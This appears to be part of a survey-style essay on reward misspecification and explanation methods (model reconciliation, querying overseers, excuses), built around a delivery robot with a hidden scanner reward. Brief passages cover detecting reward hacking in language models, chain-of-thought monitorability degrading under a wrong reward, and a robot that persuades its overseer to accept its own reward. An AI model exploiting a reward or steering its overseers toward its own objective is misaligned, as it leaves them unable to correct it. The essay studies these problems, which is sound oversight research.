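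In one example, a self-driving car has learned to stop for a pedestrian walking two dogs, but it has never seen dogs on their own. Its reward might be for stopping for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. All four rewards fit the examples, but its designers want only the one for pedestrians or dogs. A car that has learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs may drive into a lone dog.

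The tester asks the car to "explain the reward" in the familiar situation, and it gives the reward and each feature's contribution. *Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) includes a sample answer with 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for objects. The tester can see from the low figure for dogs that the car may not stop for a dog alone, even though it does the right thing here.

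If the tester rejects the explanation, the agent presents one from another reward that fits the examples, and the tester chooses the better of the two. The agent then updates the probability of each possible reward $R$:

$$P(R \mid D, C) \propto P(C \mid R)\,P(D \mid R)\,P(R).$$

Here $D$ is the set of ranked examples and $C$ is the tester's feedback. In the simplest version, $P(C \mid R)$ is zero for any reward whose explanations conflict with the feedback, which rules that reward out. The process repeats until the agent's explanations pass every test.

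If the reward is a weighted sum of features, one type of explanation, the gradient, is the list of weights. It is the same in every situation, so the tester's question amounts to asking for the whole reward, and one perfect explanation from the tester would determine all the weights. If the tester only chooses between pairs of explanations, each choice should halve the remaining possibilities on average, so seven choices should rule out about 99% of them. That calculation assumes random explanations. In the experiments, reaching the highest accuracy took 64 choices for weighted-sum rewards and 256 for other rewards.

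Mahmud and colleagues tested the method in five simulated settings that differed from the training examples. This table gives the average reward when the tester chose between pairs of explanations:

| Setting | No explanations | Gradient | Saliency map | Agent given the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water in new places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Dogs without people | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
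| Lava, absent from training | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choosing safe roads | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Coins and enemies in new colours | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradient explanations produced nearly the best possible result in every setting except choosing roads. Saliency maps made the agent much worse at handling dogs, because they show how strongly a feature affects the reward but not whether the effect is positive or negative. The tester could see that dogs affected the car's reward, but not whether the reward favoured stopping for them.

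More examples of the original kind would not have solved the problem. Without explanations, the agent stopped improving after 128 ranked pairs of examples when the reward was a weighted sum and after 1,024 when it wasn't, because the extra examples didn't include the unfamiliar situations.

The simulated tester always gave correct feedback, but a person would sometimes make mistakes. The method also needs features that people can understand. If the delivery robot's reward has a feature called "scanner", one question could reveal the reward attached to it, but if the robot represents the scanner only as a pattern of numbers, the tester may not know what she is rejecting.

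### When the robot tries to correct the overseer

An explanation of a reward can also persuade someone to accept it. Tabrez, Agrawal and Hayes (2019), in *Explanation-based Reward Coaching to Improve Human Performance via Reinforcement Learning*, designed a robot to do this. The method assumes that the robot has the true reward and that a person who plays badly is missing part of it. The robot works out how someone would act under each combination of reward terms the person might know, and picks the combination that best matches the person's behaviour. It then tells the person about the missing term that would help most.

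In the experiment, 26 people each played a version of Sudoku with the robot, using coloured blocks. When a player was about to place a block that would make the puzzle unsolvable, the robot gave a warning, and in one group it also explained which rule the move would eventually break. Eight of the ten games with only a warning ended early because the player made the move anyway, compared with two of the ten with an explanation. Players who got only a warning often said they hadn't trusted it. One player who heard the explanations wrote that it was easy to trust the robot's account of why a move was wrong "even though it was the right move".

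The robot had the correct rules, so players were right to listen to it, but the same influence would be harmful if its reward were wrong. A delivery robot using this method would see that the overseer preferred corridor A, infer that she didn't know about the scanner reward, and urge her to take it into account. The method looks only for reward terms that the person is missing, so it could never detect an extra term in the robot's own reward.

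In *Explanation through Reward Model Reconciliation using POMDP Tree Search*, Kraske, Saksena and colleagues (2023) describe a more neutral approach. In their example, a system schedules repairs at three sites. It sends both repairers to the first site, where the penalty for delay is twice as high as elsewhere, and the user suggests sending one of them to the second. The system then calculates the smallest change to its own reward weights that would make the user's choice at least as good as its own. The weight on the first site would have to fall to 0.68, so the system tells the user that they seem to give the penalty there about 70% of the weight the algorithm does.

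The user may realise they underestimated the penalty, or may reply that the algorithm's figure is too high. Kraske and colleagues mention that the process could also update the algorithm's weights, but they don't develop this. They give only a worked example, not a user study.

Their method would point to the scanner if the corridor door were open. Suppose the overseer says that the robot should have taken A. The smallest change that makes A as good as B is to reduce the scanner payment from 5 to 3, so that both routes cost 4. The robot would then tell her that she seems to value the scanner at 60% of what the robot does. She actually doesn't value it at all. The estimate is too high because one choice reveals only a limit on her weights, but the message would still identify the right term. If the door were locked, the method would fail, because no change to the reward makes A possible.

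### Faults that the agent does not suspect

An agent can also ask for help with the parts of its reward it is unsure about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) studies a robot that learns to carry a cup of coffee from demonstrations. If the cup's distance from a laptop varies a lot between demonstrations, the person may not care about the laptop or may have been concentrating on something else. The robot estimates which features the person wasn't attending to, names them, and asks for more demonstrations.

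In a study with 12 people, the robot sometimes named the feature that needed work, sometimes showed what it had learned so far, and sometimes only asked for more demonstrations. People who had only watched the robot's faulty behaviour often misidentified the feature. When the robot named it, they overwhelmingly reported concentrating on it. This is good evidence that people struggle to tell from behaviour alone which part of a reward is wrong, even when they have just heard what the robot should be doing.

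The effect on the learned reward is less certain. The reward improved on average only when the robot named the feature, but in that condition the learning algorithm also gave the named feature more weight in the new demonstrations. When Merker and colleagues applied the same weighting to every condition, the differences were no longer statistically significant. The robot also always named the right feature, because the researchers had chosen it in advance. A robot with a scanner payment in its reward function has no doubt about the payment, so it would not ask about it.

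*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to look for faults in language models without relying on the models to report them. A second network learns to distinguish a model's responses after training from its responses before, and the network's scores estimate what the training rewarded. The method then breaks each score down into contributions from features that people can try to interpret.

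The method starts with a small set of responses known to exploit the reward, for example by being needlessly long. It flags any feature that contributes far more to the scores of these responses than it usually does. The estimated rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the real ones, and the flagged features identified exploitative responses with a precision of over 90%. But the method needs examples of a fault, so it can't flag one that nobody has noticed. Without examples, someone could read through all the features, but they would have to recognise the unwanted one among many others.

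### When nothing looks wrong

Most explanations begin with a question, and nobody has a reason to ask one when a wrong objective produces the expected behaviour. Suppose the corridor door is open and someone moves the scanner from loop B to corridor A. The robot takes A, as the overseer expects. If she asks why, the minimally complete explanation is empty because A is already the best route in her model. The minimally monotonic explanation is also empty because learning about the payment would only make A look better. People do sometimes ask about behaviour they expected, as the players in the rescue game did.

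Mahmud and colleagues' tester avoids this problem by asking about the reward itself. With a language model, an overseer may also be able to read the reasoning it writes before it answers. *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) tests how well this works by training one model on a reward that matches the intended task and another on a reward that doesn't. A separate language model then reads their reasoning and judges whether each is pursuing the intended task. Training on the wrong reward made the reasoning less useful for judging this, so an overseer can't assume it will be informative when the reward is wrong, which is when she most needs it.

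Watching more of the same behaviour may not help either, because many rewards can produce it. If the scanner is on loop B and the door is open, the robot takes corridor A for any payment below 3, just as it would for no payment. Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, therefore estimate a range of possible rewards for a language model instead of a single one. They narrow the range with successive rounds of evidence and use the remaining uncertainty to identify prompts where the estimate can't be trusted.

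New evidence narrows the range only if it comes from a situation where the possible rewards lead to different behaviour. The overseer would learn nothing about a scanner payment of 2 from a hundred trips with the corridor door open. If she locked the door and opened a corridor C that cost 6, one trip would be enough to distinguish a robot with no payment, which would take C, from a robot with the payment, which would take B at a net cost of 5.

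## Asking the overseer what was expected

An overseer who locks doors to find out what a robot is pursuing does all the work herself, but the agent can do some of it. In model reconciliation, the agent uses its copy of her model to find the facts she is missing. It can also use that copy to work out what result she had in mind when she gave her instructions, then ask her about whatever remains unclear.

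Sarath Sreedharan, who helped develop model reconciliation, has since co-written three algorithms that do this. They start from different instructions: a plan, a reward function or just a goal.

### Working back from a plan

In the tea example from Mechergui, the robot can't follow the user's plan because it can't climb the ladder. The user asked only for tea, so the stated goal, $G^H$, contains one fact. The true goal, $G^*$, also includes the good leaves. Simulating the plan in $M^H$ gives the final state that the user expects, $S^H$. If the plan would give the user everything they want in their own model, then

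$$G^H \subseteq G^* \subseteq S^H.$$

The robot now has a list of facts that might matter, and anything not on the list can't be part of the goal.

Asking "Is tea all you want?" would not narrow the list, because people leave out what they can't imagine being otherwise. They wouldn't think to specify that tea should contain water, but they can easily answer if the robot asks whether they would mind tea without water. The algorithm therefore asks about one fact at a time.

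Before asking anything, the robot checks whether it can bring about every fact in $S^H$. If it can, it does so, and the result is bound to include whatever the user wanted. Otherwise, it has to find out which facts it may drop.

The user's plan contains clues about this, because people don't usually take extra steps for nothing. For each fact $f$, the robot finds the cheapest plan in $M^H$ that achieves both the stated goal and $f$, and compares its cost, $C_f$, with the cost of the user's plan:

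$$p(f \in G^*) \propto e^{-\beta\,|C(\pi^H) - C_f|}.$$

This is the noisily rational model again, and the experiments set $\beta$ to 1. Suppose the user's plan has five steps: fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. Making tea from the cheap leaves takes only two steps.

| Fact | Steps in the cheapest plan for tea and this fact | Difference from the user's plan | Relative weight |
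|---|---|---|---|
| The tea is made from good leaves | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The robot has climbed the ladder | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| The ladder is by the cupboard | 4 | 1 | 0.37 |
| The tea contains water | 2 | 3 | 0.05 |

The good leaves and the climb explain the user's plan equally well, so the robot can't tell which one the user wanted. The user certainly wants water, but it has the lowest weight because it explains none of the extra steps. The low weight does no harm, since the weights affect only the order of the questions. The robot keeps every fact on its list until the user dismisses it.

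The algorithm ranks questions by how likely the answer is to settle whether the robot can satisfy the user. It stops asking when

- the user wants a fact that the robot can't achieve
- the user wants several facts that the robot can't achieve together
- the robot can achieve everything the user has confirmed and everything it hasn't yet asked about

The climb is the only fact that the robot can't achieve, so either answer about it would settle the matter, and by Mechergui's formula the robot should ask about it first. Yet over ten runs of this example, the robot asked 4.2 questions on average, with a maximum of 8. Asking about eight facts in random order would take 4.5 on average. The climb's weight of 1 may explain this. If the program treats that weight as a probability, the formula gives every question the same value, and the order is arbitrary.

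The algorithm reduces the number of questions the robot asks, but it doesn't prevent unnecessary work. Suppose the robot asks about the climb first and the user doesn't care about it. The ladder's position is still on the list, so the robot carries the ladder to the cupboard, leaves it there and gets the good leaves some other way. A user who saw this would have good reason to ask for an explanation.

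### How often the robot had to ask

Mechergui tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems. For each one, the program removed one random fact from the goal given to the robot. It made the overseer's model by deleting preconditions and negative effects, so the simulated overseer overestimated what was possible. A program that knew the true goal answered the questions.

| Domain | Problems solved without a question | Facts that might matter | Average questions on the other problems |
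|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 0 of 5 | 3–8 | 2.6–7.3 |
| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 21–26 | 14.1 |
| Elevator | 3 of 5 | 24–25 | 6.7 and 14.0 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 12–13 | 9.8–10.8 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 42–69 | 29.3 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could recreate everything the overseer expected and didn't need to ask any questions. In the other 12, it asked roughly 63% of the possible questions, and roughly 90% in Blocksworld. Most of the reduction in questions therefore comes from the initial check, and much less from ranking the questions.

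The number of facts seems to matter less than whether the expected facts can all be true together in the robot's model. Mechergui suggests that the algorithm works best with many facts, because Blocksworld has few. But two of the Rover problems had 55 facts each, and the robot asked no questions in one and 29 in the other.

The robot's average time per problem, including the questions, never exceeded about 35 seconds. But Mechergui proves that the task is much harder in the worst case. It is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as any problem that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof starts from an arbitrary planning problem and adds an overseer who plans to use a magic action that she believes achieves the goal in one step. The robot has no such action, so to find out whether it can satisfy her it has to solve the original problem, even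 if it can ask about every fact.

Achieving more than the overseer asked for is also safe only if the list covers what she wants to avoid. A robot that made tea as asked but flooded the kitchen would satisfy $G^*$ unless the model had a fact such as "the floor is dry". Mechergui solves this by adding the opposite of each unwanted fact to the model, which gives the robot more to ask about.

### Working back from a reward

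Few overseers will write out a whole plan. Mechergui and Sreedharan's algorithm instead starts from the reward function the overseer wrote, her domain, and the agent's domain. It handles two kinds of expectation: states she wants the agent to visit and states she wants it never to enter.

It assumes that she checked the reward against every policy that is optimal in her domain. If one of those policies enters a state, she can't have forbidden that state, or she would have rejected the reward. If one of them avoids a state, she can't need the agent to visit it. This leaves two lists:

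- $\hat S^F$, the states that no optimal policy enters, which may be forbidden
- $\hat S^G$, the states that every optimal policy visits, which may be required

Both lists are usually too long, but they include everything she cares about. Reading off the states with low and high rewards would be less reliable, because people reward intermediate steps to guide the agent and don't bother to specify rewards for states they think it will always reach or can never reach.

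The agent compiles the lists with linear programs, which find the best value of a weighted sum under conditions that are also weighted sums. They suit this task because expected reward is a weighted sum of visit frequencies, which also have to be consistent with the domain:

$$\sum_a x(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\delta(s,s_0) + \gamma \sum_{s',a'} x(s',a')\,T(s',a',s).$$

Here $\delta(s,s_0)$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for any other. The equation makes the time spent in a state match how often the agent starts or arrives there. To test a state, the agent adds the condition that the policy is optimal for her reward, then looks for one policy that visits the state and another that doesn't.

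It then turns to its own domain and looks for a policy that respects both lists. Each state $s$ has a variable $d_s \geq 0$ that measures how far the policy falls short there, and the program minimises their sum:

$$\min \sum_s d_s \quad\text{such that}\quad x(s) = d_s \ \text{ for } s \in \hat S^F, \qquad x(s) + d_s \geq 0 \ \text{ for } s \in \hat S^G.$$

If every $d_s$ is zero, the agent follows the policy without asking anything. Otherwise it asks "Do I need to avoid this?" or "Do I need to visit this?" about the states where $d_s$ is positive. It turns a "yes" into a fixed condition, removes the state from the list after a "no", and then runs the program again.

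The algorithm solves the two-switch problem, in which no reward both looks right to the overseer and works. In her domain, the rewarded switch leads to the safe state, so that state goes on the required list and the unsafe one on the forbidden list. In the agent's domain, the other switch satisfies both lists, so the agent presses it without asking a question. The algorithm still can't solve the two-depot problem, because the overseer wanted a frequency between 0.4 and 0.6, and the algorithm distinguishes only between "never" and "more than never".

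The last condition is wrong as printed. Frequencies can't be negative, so $x(s) + d_s \geq 0$ is always true. The printed condition for states that the overseer has confirmed as required has the same flaw. Suppose the delivery robot is rewarded only for delivering the parcel, minus a penalty for travel. In the overseer's domain the best route is corridor A, so A and the destination are on the required list and loop B is on the forbidden list. A robot that never leaves the starting point avoids B and meets the printed condition for A and the destination, so it would stay there and ask the overseer nothing.

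Replacing the 0 with a small positive number fixes this. The robot then finds that it can't use A and can't reach the destination without B, and asks about both. If the overseer doesn't mind either way, the robot takes B. The guarantee is still weak, because a policy that delivered one parcel in a hundred could satisfy it.

The algorithm would not find the reward for passing the scanner. If the robot takes its whole reward function to be the overseer's, the best route in her domain is B, past the scanner, so the scanner goes on the required list and corridor A on the forbidden list. The robot can satisfy both by taking B, whether or not the door is locked, so it never asks the overseer. The method is only meant for rewards that looked right to the person who wrote them, and she would have rejected this one.

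### Tests on grids

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid, in which a robot had to reach a goal and avoid certain squares. The overseer was wrong about something in each, such as where the obstacles were or whether there was a moving walkway. These are the averages for the largest grid of each kind:

| Grid | Size | Questions | Time in seconds | Expectations violated by the baseline |
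|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | 11 × 11 | 14.3 | 139 | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | 11 × 11 | 11.8 | 135 | 6.0 |
| Four Rooms | 12 × 12 | 4.4 | 225 | 1.0 |
| Puddle | 11 × 11 | 2.4 | 133 | 1.3 |
| Maze | 9 × 9 | 7.5 | 35 | 1.4 |

Across all sizes, the average number of questions ranged from 1.4 to 14.3, a small fraction of the number of squares. A bigger grid always took longer but didn't always need more questions. In Puddle, the robot asked fewer on the largest grid than on the smallest.

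The baseline in the last column is a simplified version of inverse reward design. It gave a high reward to every state on the required list and a negative reward to every state on the forbidden list, without inferring the likely rewards. Both lists contain many states that the overseer doesn't care about, and the baseline couldn't query the overseer about which ones mattered. In every setting, it violated about one expectation or more on average. This is good evidence for asking questions, but weak evidence about how the full method would have done.

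The other baseline, minimax-regret querying, does use questions. It solved no problems within its 30-minute limit because it first has to compute a set of policies that grows exponentially. Mechergui and Sreedharan ran it with the status of every feature set to unknown, which is the hardest case for it.

As in the earlier tests, a program with access to the true expectations answered every question. With those answers and the right domains, the new algorithm can't violate an expectation, so the experiments measure only how much work it takes.

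The algorithm also assumes that the overseer considered every optimal policy and no others. An appendix relaxes this assumption for a noisily rational overseer, who may have had a somewhat worse policy in mind. A state then goes on the forbidden list if any sufficiently likely policy avoids it, and on the required list if any such policy visits it. This makes the lists longer and allows a state to be on both, so the robot will probably have to ask more questions.

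### What the overseer thought was unavoidable

Both of these algorithms need an exact copy of the overseer's domain. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* describes an algorithm that can work with many candidate domains and needs only a goal from the overseer.

A tourist asks an assistant for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and expects to cross the river and walk through the city centre, which they want to see. Some roads are closed for construction, so the assistant suggests the metro. The tourist gets to the museum but misses the centre. They hadn't mentioned wanting to see it because they thought every route went through it.

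A bottleneck is a state that every route to the goal passes through. The method assumes that any unstated wish is a bottleneck in the overseer's model. To test a state, it attaches a penalty to that state and a smaller reward to the goal. If the best policy still has a positive value, some route to the goal avoids the state, so the state is not a bottleneck.

The robot collects the bottlenecks from all the candidate models. There may be infinitely many candidates, since probabilities can vary continuously, but a bottleneck depends only on which moves are possible, not how likely they are. If there are finitely many states and actions, the robot therefore has finitely many cases to check.

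The robot next works out which of these bottlenecks it can visit together on its way to the goal, and plans its questions to keep the expected number low. Suppose the candidates' bottlenecks are a bridge, the centre and a market. The bridge is closed, and the assistant can include the centre or the market but not both. It asks about the bridge first. If the tourist needs to cross it, no route will work. Otherwise, the assistant asks about the centre, and asks about the market only if the tourist wants the centre. With "yes" and "no" equally likely each time, this takes 1.75 questions on average instead of three.

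The paper gives a proof that it is always best to ask first about the bottlenecks that the robot can't reach at all. This greatly reduces the planning, because the robot only needs to work out an order for the rest. But the proof leaves out another way that the questions can end early. Suppose the tourist has a 90% chance of wanting the centre, a 90% chance of wanting the market and a 10% chance of wanting the bridge. Starting with the bridge takes 2.7 questions on average. Starting with the centre and the market takes 2.1, because those two answers will probably show that no route can satisfy the tourist. The January 2025 version of *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* treats yes and no as equally likely answers, and under that assumption the rule holds in the museum example.

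That version reports tests on four kinds of grid, with three trials for each configuration. On 4 × 4 grids, the robot asked 2.0 to 3.3 questions, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 if it asked about every bottleneck. On 6 × 6 grids, it asked 13% to 40% fewer questions, but the differences were at best marginally significant. On 8 × 8 grids, it asked 3.2 questions instead of 11.6, except in Four Rooms, where both approaches took 3.2.

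Planning the questions takes a lot of computation. To check whether it can visit a set of bottlenecks, the robot has to keep track of which ones it has already passed, and each additional bottleneck doubles the number of states. With twelve bottlenecks, an 8 × 8 grid has 4,096 times as many states. On these grids, one stage of the computation took more than five minutes.

### What each algorithm needs

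| | Plan | Reward | Goal only |
|---|---|---|---|
| The overseer provides | An incomplete goal and a complete plan | A reward function | A goal |
| The agent must know | Her exact model | Her exact domain | A set of models that includes hers |
| It can discover | Facts she expected at the end | States to visit or avoid | States she thought unavoidable |
| Largest test | 69 facts | 144 squares | 64 squares |
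| Highest average number of questions | 29.3 | 14.3 | 4.3 |

The question counts aren't directly comparable, because the problems differ and a shorter list of candidates can miss more. The museum method can find only wishes that the overseer took for granted. If the tourist knows two ways to the museum and hopes for the prettier one, neither route is a bottleneck, so the assistant won't ask about them. It also won't ask about things she wants to avoid. The reward method can find those, but it requires her to have written a reward that works in her own domain.

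An error in the agent's model of the overseer's beliefs matters more here than in an ordinary explanation, where she will usually ask another question if the agent explains the wrong fact. If the agent uses the wrong model to simulate her plan, it may leave what she wanted off its list and then finish the task believing it has satisfied her. Accepting many candidate models reduces this risk but makes the list longer.

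### Letting a language model guess or ask

A language model might shorten the list by drawing on what people usually want. For the robot that carries coffee, Merker and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 which of eight features mattered to the task. It removed distractions, such as the distance to an apple, before the robot chose what to ask about. In simulation, the robot's questions then led to rewards at least as good as those from random questions.

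Language models are less good at supplying the whole list. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) compares the expectations users stated, 2.91 on average, with those six models predicted. The best model covered only around 40% of the users' expectations, even when it listed far more than users did. The models were better at predicting expectations about organisation and presentation than those that depended on practical circumstances, compliance or the particular task. An overseer with a false picture of the task is also likely to leave the second kind unstated.

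In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) adapted the tea problem for language models. In each of their 500 planning problems, the overseer had given only part of her goal and held two to four false beliefs about the starting state. Each language model received her plan and both planning models, and had to name her complete goal. None asked a question on its own initiative, though the prompt was a direct request for an answer.

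In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to ask questions first. Another language model, which knew the true goal, answered them. The table gives the share of problems in which two of the models named exactly the right goal, before and after asking:

| Domain | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 13% → 42% | 19% → 27% |
| Childsnack | 20% → 18% | 24% → 13% |
| Driverlog | 31% → 32% | 39% → 31% |
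| Rovers | 22% → 21% | 52% → 37% |
| Satellite | 4% → 8% | 12% → 11% |

Gemma clearly benefited from asking in Blocksworld, and with a different prompt the gain there was larger, from 11% to 47%. Elsewhere asking made little difference to Gemma, and it made Qwen worse in four of the five domains. The share of Qwen's answers that included goals the overseer didn't have rose from 11% to 36%. These poor results were partly due to the model that played the overseer, which sometimes gave false or confused answers. At other times it listed the whole goal, leaving nothing to infer.

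These were fairly small open-weight models, well behind the best of late 2026, so the percentages are weak evidence of what language models can do. The task was also harder than necessary. Mechergui's robot often satisfied the user without learning the exact goal, because it could achieve everything on the list. A language model connected to a planner could do the same, and would need to ask only when the planner found a conflict.

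### Whether the overseer can answer

All three algorithms assume that the overseer answers truthfully and correctly. She only has to recognise a wish when the agent mentions it, not list her wishes herself. She can plausibly do this for tea leaves and landmarks, but there is little evidence from people. The 2026 version of *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* adds a small study of how useful the approach is to people who aren't AI experts.

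In Merker and colleagues' study, naming a feature drew people's attention to it, but these people had already heard that the feature mattered. So the study doesn't show whether people can recognise a wish they have never put into words.

An overseer's false beliefs can also distort her answers. When the delivery robot asks "Do I need to avoid loop B?", its overseer still thinks that the corridor is open. She may well say yes, because the loop seems like a waste of time to her. The robot would then record B as forbidden, find no other route and give up, although she would have let it take the loop if she had known about the door. The simulated overseers couldn't make this mistake, because their answers came from the true goal and not from their beliefs.

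The remedy is for the robot to explain before asking. If it first tells her that the door is locked, her answer will be about the choice it actually faces. None of the three algorithms includes this step, though each already has the model of her beliefs needed to choose the explanation.

Even a well-informed overseer may not have a yes-or-no answer. A user may want the good leaves but prefer cheap tea to none. The algorithms treat every "yes" as an absolute requirement, so if the robot can't get the good leaves, it makes no tea. It reports that no plan exists, without telling the user what they could change to make one possible.

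## Explaining the designer's goal and how to change the behaviour

The tea robot that can't reach the good leaves could tell the user that it would make the right tea if someone moved the leaves to a lower shelf. In *Coming Up with Good Excuses*, Göbelbecker, Keller and colleagues (2010) use the term "excuse" for a small change to the task, like this one, that would let the agent find a plan. In their example, a household robot can't tidy the kitchen table because the kitchen door is locked, and its excuse is that it could do the job if the door were unlocked.

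Göbelbecker and colleagues let an excuse change the starting state but not the goal, because an agent that drops its goal hasn't explained anything. A robot that has to reach a room also can't offer the excuse that it would succeed if it were already there. They prefer excuses that get closer to the root of the problem. If a robot has to enter a locked room and the key is behind another locked door, unlocking the room would be enough, but putting the key within reach is a better excuse because the robot could then unlock the room itself.

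This kind of excuse applies only when the agent has no plan, but the delivery robot has a plan that its overseer didn't expect. Caglar therefore defines excuses more generally. The agent has a list of permitted edits, $U$, which may change the surroundings or the agent itself, and each edit has a cost. An excuse is a set of edits from $U$ that makes a chosen plan optimal. If the chosen plan is the one the overseer expected, the excuse shows what would have to change for the agent to follow it.

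### Joining an excuse to an explanation

An excuse reverses model reconciliation by changing the agent's model until the overseer's plan is optimal. She needs both methods, an explanation to learn why she didn't get the behaviour she wanted and an excuse to learn how to get it. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020), a survey, suggested that changing the AI system's model could lead to explanations people can act on, but found no such explanations in planning at the time.

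Caglar's dissertation combines the two in what it calls an actionable reconciliation explanation. This work also appeared separately as *Excuse My Explanations* (2025), written with Zahra Zahedi and Sarath Sreedharan. The combined explanation is a pair $\langle \mathcal{E}, \zeta \rangle$, where $\mathcal{E}$ is a set of true updates to the overseer's model and $\zeta$ is an excuse. If $\pi^R$ is the agent's plan and $\pi^H$ the plan the overseer expected, the pair has to meet three conditions:

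1. Every edit in $\zeta$ is on the permitted list $U$.
2. $\pi^R$ is optimal in $M^H + \mathcal{E}$.
3. $\pi^H$ is optimal in both $M^H + \mathcal{E} + \zeta$ and $M^R + \zeta$.

The second condition is the usual test for a complete explanation. The third requires the excuse to work on the actual agent and to make sense to the overseer.

These conditions still allow an excuse that puzzles the overseer. In Caglar's example of the robot that avoids a locked door, the corridor beyond the door is also dark, and the robot can't move in the dark. The overseer knows the lights are off but not that this matters. If the robot tells her only about the locked door, then asks her to unlock it and switch on the lights, she will wonder why it needs the lights. Caglar therefore wants the minimal explanation that makes every part of the excuse look necessary to her.

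A two-level search finds it. The outer search looks for explanations in order of cost, as in ordinary model reconciliation. Each time it finds a complete one, an inner search looks for the cheapest excuse that would make the expected plan optimal in the overseer's updated model. If that excuse, or another of the same cost, also works in the agent's model, the search is over. Otherwise the outer search moves on to another explanation. (The dissertation's formal definition of a minimal excuse refers to the overseer's original model. Her plan is already optimal there, so no edits would ever seem necessary to her. The algorithm uses the updated model, as the argument requires.)

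### Both reasons for taking the loop

Suppose the delivery robot's permitted edits are unlocking the corridor door and removing the scanner payment. The search would go as follows:

| What the robot has told the overseer | Cheapest excuse in her updated model | Would the robot then take A? |
|---|---|---|
| The door is locked | Unlock the door | No, because B's net cost of 2 is still below A's cost of 4 |
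| The scanner gives a reward of 5 | Remove the payment | No, because the door is still locked |
| Both | Unlock the door and remove the payment | Yes |

Each fact fully explains the route, but neither is enough by itself. The robot has to tell the overseer both, so she learns about the wrong reward even if she never thinks to ask about it. The result contains two updates and two edits, whereas a separate explanation and excuse would have contained three items in total, because one update is enough to explain the route. Caglar proves that the combined version can never contain fewer items than the two separate ones together.

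The robot has to mention the scanner because she wanted a route that the payment makes worse than B. If the payment is 3 or less, unlocking the door is enough to make A optimal, and the robot needn't mention the scanner. At exactly 3 the two routes are equally good, so the robot could truthfully offer to make A optimal and still take B.

The method also depends on which edits are permitted. If the only one is unlocking the door, A cannot be made optimal and no actionable explanation exists. Caglar notes that this can happen, whereas an ordinary explanation always exists. The permitted edits must therefore include changes to the reward, but the dissertation's editable features cover only the starting state, the goal, and the actions' preconditions and effects. These would cover the scanner if passing it were part of the robot's goal, but not if the robot only received a reward for passing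 it. Adding costs and rewards seems straightforward, since other work on model reconciliation already treats costs as features.

Even then, the easiest change may not be the right one. If putting a barrier across loop B were easier than changing the reward, the robot would suggest unlocking the door and blocking the loop. It would still tell the overseer about the reward for loop B, because otherwise the barrier would look unnecessary. But if she followed its advice without thinking about the reason, the robot would take corridor A and still have the wrong reward.

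### Computing the combined explanation

Caglar first tested the search on 25 standard planning problems, where edits could only add facts to the starting state. Finding the combined explanation took about as long as finding an explanation and an excuse separately. The slowest problem took just over ten minutes, and finding the ordinary explanation alone would have taken nearly that long.

Another 15 problems were meant to require extra explanation, as in the dark corridor. In 13 of them the combined version was one item longer than its separate parts, and in the other two they were the same length. The search took about 1.5 times as long as finding the parts separately. None of the 40 problems involved an edit to a goal or reward.

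### Whether people find the combination more useful

Caglar also compared the three kinds of answer in a study with 93 people, three of whom failed an attention check. Of the remaining 90, 29 received only excuses, 31 only explanations, and 30 both. Each person watched videos of a robot arm in two tasks.

In one task, the robot had to group blocks by colour, and it made two swaps where one seemed enough. The explanation was that one red block was heavy and the robot couldn't lift heavy blocks. The excuse was that it could have made the single swap if that block had been lighter. In the other task, the robot couldn't stack a clear block because it couldn't pick it up from the table. It could have done so if the block had been on a purple divider.

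Participants rated each answer for satisfaction, clarity and actionability, which meant how far they agreed that they understood how to make the robot do the task the way they wanted. After both tasks, they rated their trust in the robot and their workload. These are the average ratings, converted to a scale from 0 to 1:

| | Excuse | Explanation | Combination | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
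| Satisfaction | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.41 | No |
| Clarity | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.68 | Yes |
| Actionability | 0.47 | 0.34 | 0.65 | Yes |
| Trust | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.27 | No |
| Workload | 0.32 | 0.27 | 0.29 | No |

People found the combination more actionable than an excuse (p = 0.008) or an explanation (p < 0.001). They also found it clearer than an excuse (p = 0.002), but its advantage in clarity over an explanation was not quite significant (p = 0.057). The difference in actionability between an excuse and an explanation was also not quite significant (p = 0.051).

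The most interesting comparison is between the combined explanation and the excuse, because both told people what would have to change. Caglar suggests that people struggle to use a list of changes without knowing the reasons for them, which fits the idea behind the combined explanation. However, nobody in the study had to change anything, so the study measured only whether people felt they could. The tests for clarity and actionability treated each person's two ratings as if they came from different people, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

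Caglar attributes the lack of any difference in trust to the robot behaving identically in every group and participants risking nothing. There may be other reasons. In *REX* (2024), a study of robots that repair their own failures, the robot made a repair in both cases, but people trusted it more when it explained the reasoning behind the conflict and the repair than when it named only the type of conflict. Those people had seen the robot act unprompted, and the explanation showed them that the action was deliberate, whereas Caglar's robot fixed nothing. It was arguably appropriate that its ratings stayed low, since a good explanation of why a robot can't lift a block doesn't make it any better at lifting.

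### When the goal belongs to the designer

The delivery robot's overseer would learn from an actionable explanation to remove the reward for passing the scanner, but not who added it or why. It may be left over from an earlier task, or somebody may want the robot to pass the scanner. Someone with that aim could achieve it even with a robot whose reward is good, by locking the corridor door so that the only route left goes past the scanner.

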